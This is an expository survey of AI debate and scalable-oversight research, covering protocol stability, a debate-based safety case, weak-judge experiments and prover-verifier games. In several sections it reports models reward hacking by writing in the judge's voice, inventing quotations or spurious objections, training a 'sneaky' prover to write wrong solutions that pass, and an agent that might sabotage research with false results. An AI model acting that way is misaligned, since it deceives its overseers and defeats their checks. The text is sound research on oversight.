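Suppose Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One mistake among the 50 would overturn her conclusion, and checking one of them at random has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. To be certain, Bob would have to check all 50. He can avoid this by pointing out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if she has counted correctly.

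The measure behind this is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight with which he can do this:

sensitivity = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

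When Alice lists 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If she lists 50, each paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this quantity equals the ρ in their corrected definition of stability.

| What Alice says about the 99 papers | Sensitivity at one level | Sensitivity over three levels |
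|---|---|---|
| All 99 support the claim, and a majority is enough | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 support it, and a majority is enough | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 support it, and a majority is enough | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all of them must | 99 | 970,299 |

If Alice's main answer is wrong, she must have answered some subclaims wrongly, and correcting those answers would change her conclusion. These subclaims therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. The total is at most the agreed limit ρ, so he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies to that false answer at the next level, so after d levels Bob catches the lie and Alice loses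 with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

Suppose each of the 99 papers depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on another 99. The bottom level then has 99³ = 970,299 claims. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, a single debate catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. To catch it 95 per cent of the time, the debaters need to repeat the debate 191 times, so the judge looks at 191 claims instead of almost a million.

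This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice.

The opponent also does less than a debater usually does. If the argument is not too sensitive, he picks a subclaim at random, which the judge could do herself if she could calculate the weights. The method is therefore more like spot checks by a single reviewer than like the original game, in which the opponent had to know where the weak point was. Li and colleagues mention 2026 work by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that needs no opponent for computations that stay correct when a small share of their judgments is corrupted.

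By the theorem, an honest Alice always wins if she has a stable argument and can solve every subclaim. But in the model, the human judge is always right about claims at the bottom. If judges wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true claims, an honest Alice would win all 191 debates only about 15 per cent of the time. The judge could allow for this by counting Alice's losses. An honest Alice would lose about 1 per cent of debates, and a dishonest Alice would lose at least 2.5 per cent if judges also accepted 1 per cent of false claims. Telling these rates apart reliably would take considerably more than 191 debates.

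### Proofs in which every step must hold

Ordinary deductive arguments do very badly on this measure. Suppose a proof has 1,024 final steps, and Alice splits it into halves, then quarters, and so on for ten levels. When she says that both halves are correct, each half is a sensitive block by itself, because the proof fails if either is wrong. Each half therefore needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 2.

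Over ten levels, this comes to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the number of final steps. If the proof contains one error, a single debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. The debates would then do worse than checking each step once, because with random draws it would take 3,067 debates to find the error 95 per cent of the time.

Splitting the proof differently does not help. If Alice presented all 1,024 steps at once, the sensitivity at that single level would be 1,024. Whether she loses outright depends on the limit the parties have agreed on. With a limit of 2, she could present the proof, but the parties would need a thousand or more debates. To keep the total over ten levels down to 64, as in the example with the papers, they would need a limit of about 1.5, and Bob could then reject the proof at the first split.

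Arguing that a proof is wrong is much easier than arguing that it is right. Suppose Alice says that the first half contains an error and the second half does not. Her conclusion changes only if she is mistaken about the first half, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob always picks that half. If she can keep locating the error, one debate is enough. A correct proof may therefore be impractical to defend even when a flawed proof of the same length, with an error the debaters know, causes no difficulty.

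Li and colleagues prove that better rules could not avoid this cost within their model. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, anyone who wants to be right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

judgments of final claims. For a 5 per cent chance of error, this is 922 judgments for the proof with 1,024 steps and 58 for the example with a sensitivity of 4 at three levels. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and both he and the judge can see the entire breakdown of the argument.

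It depends on two assumptions. The first is that the final claims raise different questions, since if all 1,024 steps raised the same question, one judgment would settle them. The second, more important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. The judge and Bob can ask for a judgment and learn the answer, but they cannot use any knowledge of how people arrive at it or infer from one answer what the others are likely to be.

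The judgments counted in this bound include Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so the bound does not limit how often the debaters have to consult an actual person. A proof of 1,024 steps would cause no trouble under the 2023 rules, because Bob could read every step himself and show the judge the one that was wrong. The later rules were meant to handle arguments so long that even the AI systems cannot go through them.

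A real Bob may also know more than the Bob in the model. A mathematician reading a faulty proof will often suspect a particular lemma long before she can say what is wrong with it, so she could find the flaw much faster than by searching at random. Li and colleagues leave open whether debate rules could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Is it right to distrust fragile arguments?

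Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural. They argue that people should be very suspicious of any argument that rests on many imprecise human judgments if a mistake in any one of them could overturn it. This is convincing where the judgments are imprecise. Suppose someone judges each of 1,024 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently, which would be good accuracy for questions such as whether a study has serious flaws. Her chance of judging them all correctly is about 1 in 30,000. She can't rely on an argument that needs every step, even if the argument is sound.

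The defence is weaker where individual judgments are precise. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had to rule out several thousand graphs, and failing to rule out even one would have left it incomplete. The proof is extremely fragile by the measure of Li and colleagues, but that is not a good reason to doubt it once a proof assistant has checked the steps, because proof assistants make hardly any mistakes. For mathematics the loss is therefore not very serious, provided that someone can formalise the argument and a computer can finish checking it.

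In theory, mathematicians can also rewrite their arguments in a stable form. The PCP theorem shows that anyone with a solution that a computer can check quickly can rewrite it so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing if it is wrong. The rewriting spreads every error over the whole text, which makes a fragile argument suitable for spot checks. But it requires an exact description of the original checking procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false when the checking depends on a black box, and nobody can write out the program by which a lawyer decides that a clause is ambiguous.

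The most serious losses are therefore arguments that need human judgment at every step and fail if any step is wrong. The contract that opens the 2023 paper is one example. If each of its 3,000 clauses must be right, the claim that the contract is right has a sensitivity of 3,000. Debaters can still handle it under the older rules by writing out the reasons for each clause, as long as those reasons don't become too long. The claim that a large program has no security holes has the same form.

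Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a repair for arguments that rest on human judgments. Alice would gather several independent pieces of evidence for each judgment, and the majority would decide it. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, Alice may be able to win with a false claim, so safety depends on the judge checking independence in another way.

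The repair also relied on the original definition of stability with conditional probabilities, and it does not lower the sensitivity that Li and colleagues measure. Voting makes the verdict on each step more reliable, but it does not make a false step easier to find. Suppose ten steps must all hold, and a majority vote among nine pieces of evidence decides each step. If one step is false, as few as five of the 90 pieces may be bad, so a random check finds a bad one only 1 time in 18. Without the extra evidence, Bob would have found the false step 1 time in 10.

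Alice can make her argument more stable by claiming less. Suppose she wants to show that all 1,000 functions in a program handle bad input safely. That claim has a sensitivity of 1,000. If she claims only that at least 990 of them do, she is wrong only if at least 11 are unsafe, and the sensitivity falls to about 91. The weaker claim is good enough for a company that wants to estimate how much repair work it has, but it allows up to ten unsafe functions, and an attacker may need only one.

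### When the judge gives no answer

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers what these rejections would mean for an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The one in the paper concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent by prover-estimator debate, keeps it in a data centre without outside connections, and continues to train it while it works. Another version of the model debates each of the agent's research papers several times, and the company uses a paper only if it passes every time.

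They assume for this plan that the arguments are stable, and they leave a blank where the evidence should go. They do not consider the gap dangerous in itself, because the protocol returns no answer if a question has no stable argument. Instability therefore makes the system less useful but does not cause false outputs. They describe it as "safe for all queries but useful only for stable queries".

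These rules work only if people treat a loss in the debate as a missing answer. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Alice loses when her argument is too sensitive. If the company recorded her loss as a finding that her claim is false, it would turn a refusal to judge into a false rejection. Suppose the agent reports that a safety test has no loopholes, and Bob shows that the agent's argument is fragile. The company has then learned nothing about whether the test has loopholes, and it must decide without the agent's help whether to use the test.

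Stability is only one of the conditions for avoiding false outputs. Buhl and colleagues also assume that human judges have no large systematic biases on the questions that reach them, and that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. They note that prover-estimator debate, unlike debate with cross-examination, does not stop Alice from changing a word's meaning between subclaims, so even a stable argument could depend on such a change.

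It is unclear how much usefulness the company would lose. Buhl and colleagues list as open questions whether instability is a problem in practice and whether new rules could relax the requirement, perhaps by aiming for honesty instead of correctness. Like Barnes and Christiano, they worry about truths that people know only from long experience. AI research may contain many of these, because good researchers often cannot say why one experiment looks more promising than another.

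## Weaker judges in experiments on stories, code and puzzles

Theorists can assume that the judge is always right about the last small claim. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments with judges who make mistakes. These experiments use a simpler kind of debate, in which the debaters argue for a few rounds and the judge reads the whole exchange before ruling on the answer. Most of the debaters are AI models, unlike in the physics debates of 2019 and 2020. The researchers have an answer key, so they can count how often the correct side lost. Finding out why it lost is harder and usually means reading transcripts.

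### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers, and reported in 2022 that neither one nor two turns of debate made human judges significantly more accurate.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, so she had to rely on what the debaters told her about it. Debate now helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Among other mistakes, judges sometimes ended the exchange too early, when another reply might have exposed a misleading claim.

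Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. They used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). The judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, both able to read the story, argued for three rounds in statements of up to 150 words. For each statement, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, a single copy defended the wrong answer half the time.

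| Judge | Accuracy with the question only | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The correct side therefore lost 12 per cent of the debates before human judges and 24 per cent of those before model judges. Because the judges chose between two rival answers, every wrong verdict both accepted a false answer and rejected a true one, so this experiment cannot show which of the two errors debate prevents.

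Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case that a human judge got wrong. In debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations, so the judge never saw the better evidence in the story. In consultancy, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer, whereas an opponent would have had a reason to supply them.

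Making the speakers more persuasive made judges more accurate in debate, because it helped the side with the correct answer more. In consultancy, it helped the consultants with wrong answers more, so judges became less accurate. This supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debaters can quote from a text.

The human judges also stated how confident they were. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and 94 per cent of the verdicts on them were correct. At these rates, a judge who heard 100 debates would rule on 65 and get about 4 wrong, compared with 12 if she ruled on all of them. But she would also withhold a verdict in about 27 debates where her first inclination was right.

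### What a quotation can show

A judge who has not read the story cannot tell whether a debater is inventing the plot. Khan and colleagues therefore gave the debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. Model judges did worse when they saw arguments without quotations. They did best when they saw quotations without arguments, because debaters could defend the wrong answer more easily in free prose. Some model judges still believed quotations marked as unverified, although they were instructed not to.

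Quotation lets a judge check some sound arguments that they could not otherwise examine. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain in a 5,000-word story ever suspects her navigator. If she does, a debater may be able to prove it by quoting one sentence. If she never does, the evidence is that the story contains no such sentence, which no quotation can show. The opponent's failure to quote one is weak evidence that none exists, but the opponent may still confuse the judge by quoting an ambiguous remark.

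Arguments about the story as a whole are even harder. A reader may be right that the narrator slowly stops believing his own account, yet be unable to point to any passage where this happens. Each quotation she picks could have an innocent explanation, and her opponent can quote passages where the narrator sounds sincere. The word limit makes this worse, because the two sides together have 900 words to discuss a story more than five times that length.

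Such cases were probably rare because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. The 88 per cent figure therefore applies to questions with clear answers, where a good quotation is more likely to exist. They also warn that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and that some of a strong model's knowledge may be hard to cite.

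### When the judge can see everything

When the story is hidden from the judge, a debater can help her by telling her something she doesn't know. That doesn't show that debate helps her judge an argument when she already has all the facts. In 2024 a team led by Zachary Kenton tested weak judges and stronger debaters on hidden texts and on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks. When nothing was hidden, debate had a much smaller advantage over consultancy, and sometimes none.

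Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The judge sees the whole task and the proposed solution.

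One model, the proposer, writes the solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend a position it believes to be false, and both can win if the solution is correct. A weaker model then decides whether to accept the solution. The researchers compared four formats:

- The judge sees only the solution.
- In consultancy, the proposer also defends the solution over two rounds.
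- In the short form of debate, the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening statement.
- In full debate, the proposer and the critic both speak over two rounds.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 80 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore use a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, they calculate

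F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C),

where A is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, B the number of wrong ones she accepts, and C the number of correct ones she rejects. They calculate a second F1 for wrong solutions, counting rejections as successes, and take the average. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on the first part and 0 on the second, so her macro-F1 is only 0.44.

In the table, the arrows point from the consultancy results to the debate results. Both kinds of error are given as percentages of all verdicts, and the last column covers only a sample of correct verdicts.

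| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | False acceptances | False rejections | Verdicts where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 100% → 100% |
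| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and had no detectable effect on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. With the first three, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 points while false rejections stayed roughly flat. This matters for training because a false acceptance rewards a model for a wrong solution, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward.

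Opus 4.6 got 47 of 119 puzzles wrong. Opus 4.5 accepted 33 of these wrong answers in consultancy and still accepted 22 in debate. The critic had endorsed about half of them. Critics usually went wrong by checking a grid against the proposer's rule without testing whether the rule was right.

### Correct solutions that the judge rejected

The judges rejected correct puzzle solutions most often when they saw no arguments. In that condition, Opus 4.5 rejected 25 of 72 correct grids and Gemini 3 Flash rejected 13. The judges tried to solve the puzzles themselves but were not very good at it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent on its own. A judge would typically find a slightly wrong rule and reject the correct grid for not fitting it.

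When the proposer explained its solution, Opus 4.5 rejected only three correct grids and Gemini 3 Flash only one. The explanation helped the judges recognise a rule that they could not have found themselves. But wrong explanations were persuasive too. Opus 4.5 accepted 19 wrong grids when it saw them without comment and 33 when the proposer defended them.

The critic's opening statement reduced false rejections just as well, to one for Opus 4.5 and none for Gemini 3 Flash, even though the proposer had not defended its solution. A critic that is free to agree can endorse a correct solution and explain why it is right. So when the judges rejected correct solutions to these puzzles, it was mostly because the solutions had not been explained, and it did not matter much which model gave the explanation.

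How much debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. For Opus 4.5, false acceptances were 9 points lower in debate than in consultancy, but slightly higher than when the judge saw the solution alone. Debate therefore undid most of the harm the proposer's advocacy had caused. For the other two successful pairs, debate beat both baselines.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic can tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

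The first condition failed for the two pairs in which debate did not help. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic could help its judge much. The critics in every pair were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone was not enough to make debate help.

The second condition failed for the same two pairs. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had done its own checking 82 per cent of the time. With a critic present, the share fell to 31 per cent, and in the short form of debate it fell to 16 per cent. The judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of doing its own checking.

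These percentages come from Claude Opus, which read samples of 51 to 89 verdicts and answered a fixed list of questions about each verdict. No person has checked its labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be due to sampling chance. A more serious limitation is that there were only five pairs, and in each pair either both conditions held or neither did. The results therefore cannot show whether a better critic would help a lazy judge, or whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself.

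Two transcripts show the difference between checking and summarising. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The program reported failure only if s was smaller than n or larger than n(n + 1)/2. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the program, it ran through the published examples and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge then made up its own test, with n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest tree has subtrees of sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. The program should therefore have reported failure but did not, so the judge rejected it.

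In the other problem, the critic noticed that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic mistakenly said it printed 0, but was right that the program failed. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not contain. The judge accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence, although it could have settled the dispute by following three lines of code.

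### When instructions to be sceptical backfire

A judge can also invent objections. In a programming problem about forming two teams, the proposer and the critic agreed that the program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it on the grounds that one line would overwrite the end of a list, but the line above prevented this. The judge also traced an example by hand and got two different outputs, both wrong.

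The researchers suspected that their own instructions were causing some of the judge's errors. They had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently, which can lead a judge that makes mistakes in long calculations to find errors that do not exist. When they removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose by about 8 points in consultancy but only 1.4 points in debate. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from instructions that had handicapped the judge in consultancy.

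A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, was the same model as the debaters. With this judge, the advantage of debate was only 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 points with the simpler ones, and the latter could be due to chance. It did better than the weaker judge when there was no critic, and about as well when there was one. Removing the instructions did not help every judge, though. gpt-oss-20B did worse without them, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format.

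Later speeches made little difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict after the short debate as after the full one in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Asking a critic once therefore works about as well as a full debate and takes less computation, at least for rating finished solutions. Khan and colleagues likewise found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

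An experiment can also record a defeat for the correct side when the answer key is wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tried debate on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, and found that judges accepted 90 per cent of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw the solution alone. They attribute this mostly to faulty tests. In one problem, a series of dates was defined to include both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January gives ten dates. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge approved them, but this counted as an error because the test accepted only nine. An automated review flagged defects in 57 per cent of the 1,140 problems.

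### Training debaters on the judge's verdicts

Training tests a judge harder than a single round of questions does, because a model rewarded for winning will learn any trick that works. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as rewards. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

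In one experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained on competition problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In debate, Bob first writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The same model plays Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

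In the baseline, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent with rewards based on the answer key, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The difference at the peak is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate's more useful effect is that accuracy stayed near its peak, since people without an answer key would not know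 when to stop training.

It is harder to say how often the correct side lost. Kenton and colleagues summarise the judge's performance as a correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which falls both when the judge rejects a right answer and when it accepts a wrong one. But Bob gains whenever Alice loses, even if she is right. Early in training he often conceded that her solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, yet he learned to attack them. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles seldom won him a majority of the votes.

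Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem. Alice must then have lost most of the debates in which she was right, since a model of her ability solves well over half of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The word limit prevented this, but it also stopped Bob from making sound criticisms of subtle errors that take 400 words to explain.

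A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In this case, giving Alice a chance to reply did make the judge's verdicts more reliable, perhaps because the judge could not check Bob's claims without her help.

### Is the truth harder to teach than an objection?

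Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, using the answer key and an Alice who no longer learned. In one version, Bob only had to say whether her solution was correct, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending Alice or refuting her, and he improved only slowly. A model like Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions, so his difficulty was at least partly in persuading the judge.

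The researchers conclude that convincing a judge of the true solution appears considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, the judge will reject many sound arguments, because objections sway it much more easily than explanations do. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers compared persuading the judge with classifying solutions, not with pointing out mistakes, and they caution that the rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable. They did not investigate the cause, but suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely have changed its first opinion.

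Because the rewards depend only on Alice's final answer, she can also win with a bad argument for a correct answer. This makes judging harder, because her answer may still be right even if Bob shows that one of her steps is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. A judge who was ruling on the argument could stop once Bob had shown the error.

Kenton and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2026 with less favourable results. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them. Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts. A critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

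### A few fact checks can make matters worse

One way to help a judge who cannot see the evidence is to let the judge check some of the facts. A small experiment in 2026 tested this with debates about three fictional continents. The debaters could read a page-long description of each continent, but the judge could not. The judge could ask another model, the oracle, whether the description supported a debater's statement. The debaters and the oracle were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and the judge was either another copy or a much smaller model. There were three debates on each of 106 questions.

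| Questions to the oracle | Dishonest wins, larger judge | Dishonest wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The honest side lost only 6 of 318 debates before the larger judge when there were no fact checks, but lost 30 when each debate had two. The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes.

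About 60 per cent of these cases with the larger judge began when the oracle wrongly denied a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the body had paid but did not mention a dispute. The oracle should have replied that the text did not address this, but it said no, which made the honest debater look like a liar.

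About 80 per cent of the cases with the smaller judge had a different cause. The judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and trusted that debater more when the oracle confirmed it. Suppose a debater claims that a blockade weakened a country's economy, and the judge confirms that the country lost its supply of tin. This doesn't establish that the economy weakened, because the country may have gained far more by learning to smelt iron.

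A better oracle might prevent the first kind of mistake, so the results partly reflect a fault in the design. The second kind could happen even if every fact check were accurate, because a debater can fill a case with true statements and hope that the judge checks one of them. Spot checks have a similar problem when a dishonest arguer can steer them.

The recovery with 20 questions is uncertain because it rests on only 39 debates. If the dishonest side's true win rate were 5.3 per cent, the rate observed with five questions, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight. The larger judge's near-perfect record without any checks is also puzzling, because that judge had no information about these continents. The correct answers may have sounded more specific. Without reported results for a judge given only the question and the two answers, it is unclear how much the debates contributed.

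### What the judge expects before the debate

The judges in these experiments began with tendencies of their own, even though nobody has firm opinions about the plot of an unread story or the history of an invented continent. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers. The models also tended to be overconfident, while the human judges who heard debates were underconfident.

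Elasky and colleagues found that these starting tendencies affected which errors debate corrected. When shown only the solution, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many answers, and the critic mainly led them to reject wrong ones. Opus 4.5 accepted too few, and the critic mainly led it to accept correct ones. Seeing the critic's opening statement raised Opus 4.5's acceptance of correct grids by 33 points and of wrong grids by 8.5 points.

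The share of solutions that are correct also affects how much a judge's acceptance can be trusted. In the debates with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, about 74 per cent of the programs were correct. The judge rejected about 5 per cent of these and accepted about a third of the wrong ones, so 89 per cent of the programs it accepted were correct. If only half of the programs had been correct and the judge had made errors at the same rates, about 74 per cent of the accepted programs would have been correct. A person relying on the judge would then need more evidence before accepting a program, even though the judge would be no worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

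## Training a model to write solutions a weaker checker can follow

In the puzzle experiments, judges rejected far fewer correct solutions when a model explained them. Prover-verifier games train a model to write such explanations. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover gets more reward when the verifier recognises its solutions as correct. This training adapts the answers to a fallible reader, rather than the questions as Zhang and colleagues do.

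Cem Anil and colleagues used prover-verifier games in 2021 for yes-or-no problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes how Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to school mathematics and tested the resulting solutions on people. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error, so "legible" means nearly the same as "scrutinisable".

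### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers gave each model half of a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, so the two never trained on the same problem.

1. The verifier studies a mixture of correct and wrong solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
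2. The prover practises two roles, and its instructions tell it which one to play. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The round ends when the sneaky solutions score as high as the helpful ones. The researchers add both kinds to the verifier's training data and retrain both models from their starting points.

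OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, shows how the sneaky solutions to one problem changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a verifier can catch this error only by comparing the solution with the question.

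The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose four solutions score 2 above the average, 1 above, 1 below and 2 below. If the first is correct and the second wrong, a helpful prover gets +2 for the first and −1 for the second, while a sneaky prover gets −2 and +1. The last two solutions get −1 in either role, whether or not they are correct. The helpful prover therefore gets no more reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores below average than for a wrong one.

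### Readable solutions and less accurate answers

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with a limit of 45 seconds each. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

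When the prover trained against the verifier instead, people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's. But the prover's own accuracy rose only half as much as it did when it trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its final accuracy at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when it trained for correctness alone. The accuracy lost in making a model's work easier for others to check is called the "legibility tax".

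The accuracy a model loses by being trained to write readable solutions can outweigh the benefit to the person checking them. As a rough illustration, suppose the readable model is right 60 per cent of the time and the unreadable model 80 per cent. A person misjudges 10 per cent of readable solutions and 20 per cent of unreadable ones, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 100 solutions from each model, she accepts 54 correct and 4 wrong ones from the readable model, and 64 correct and 4 wrong ones from the unreadable model, so she does better with the unreadable model. If the readable model also reached 80 per cent accuracy, she would accept 72 correct solutions and only 2 wrong ones.

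These figures might not carry over to difficult problems, where unreadable solutions could cause people far more trouble. The checkers in the experiment could presumably have solved most of the school problems themselves with a little more time, so they were limited by time rather than knowledge.

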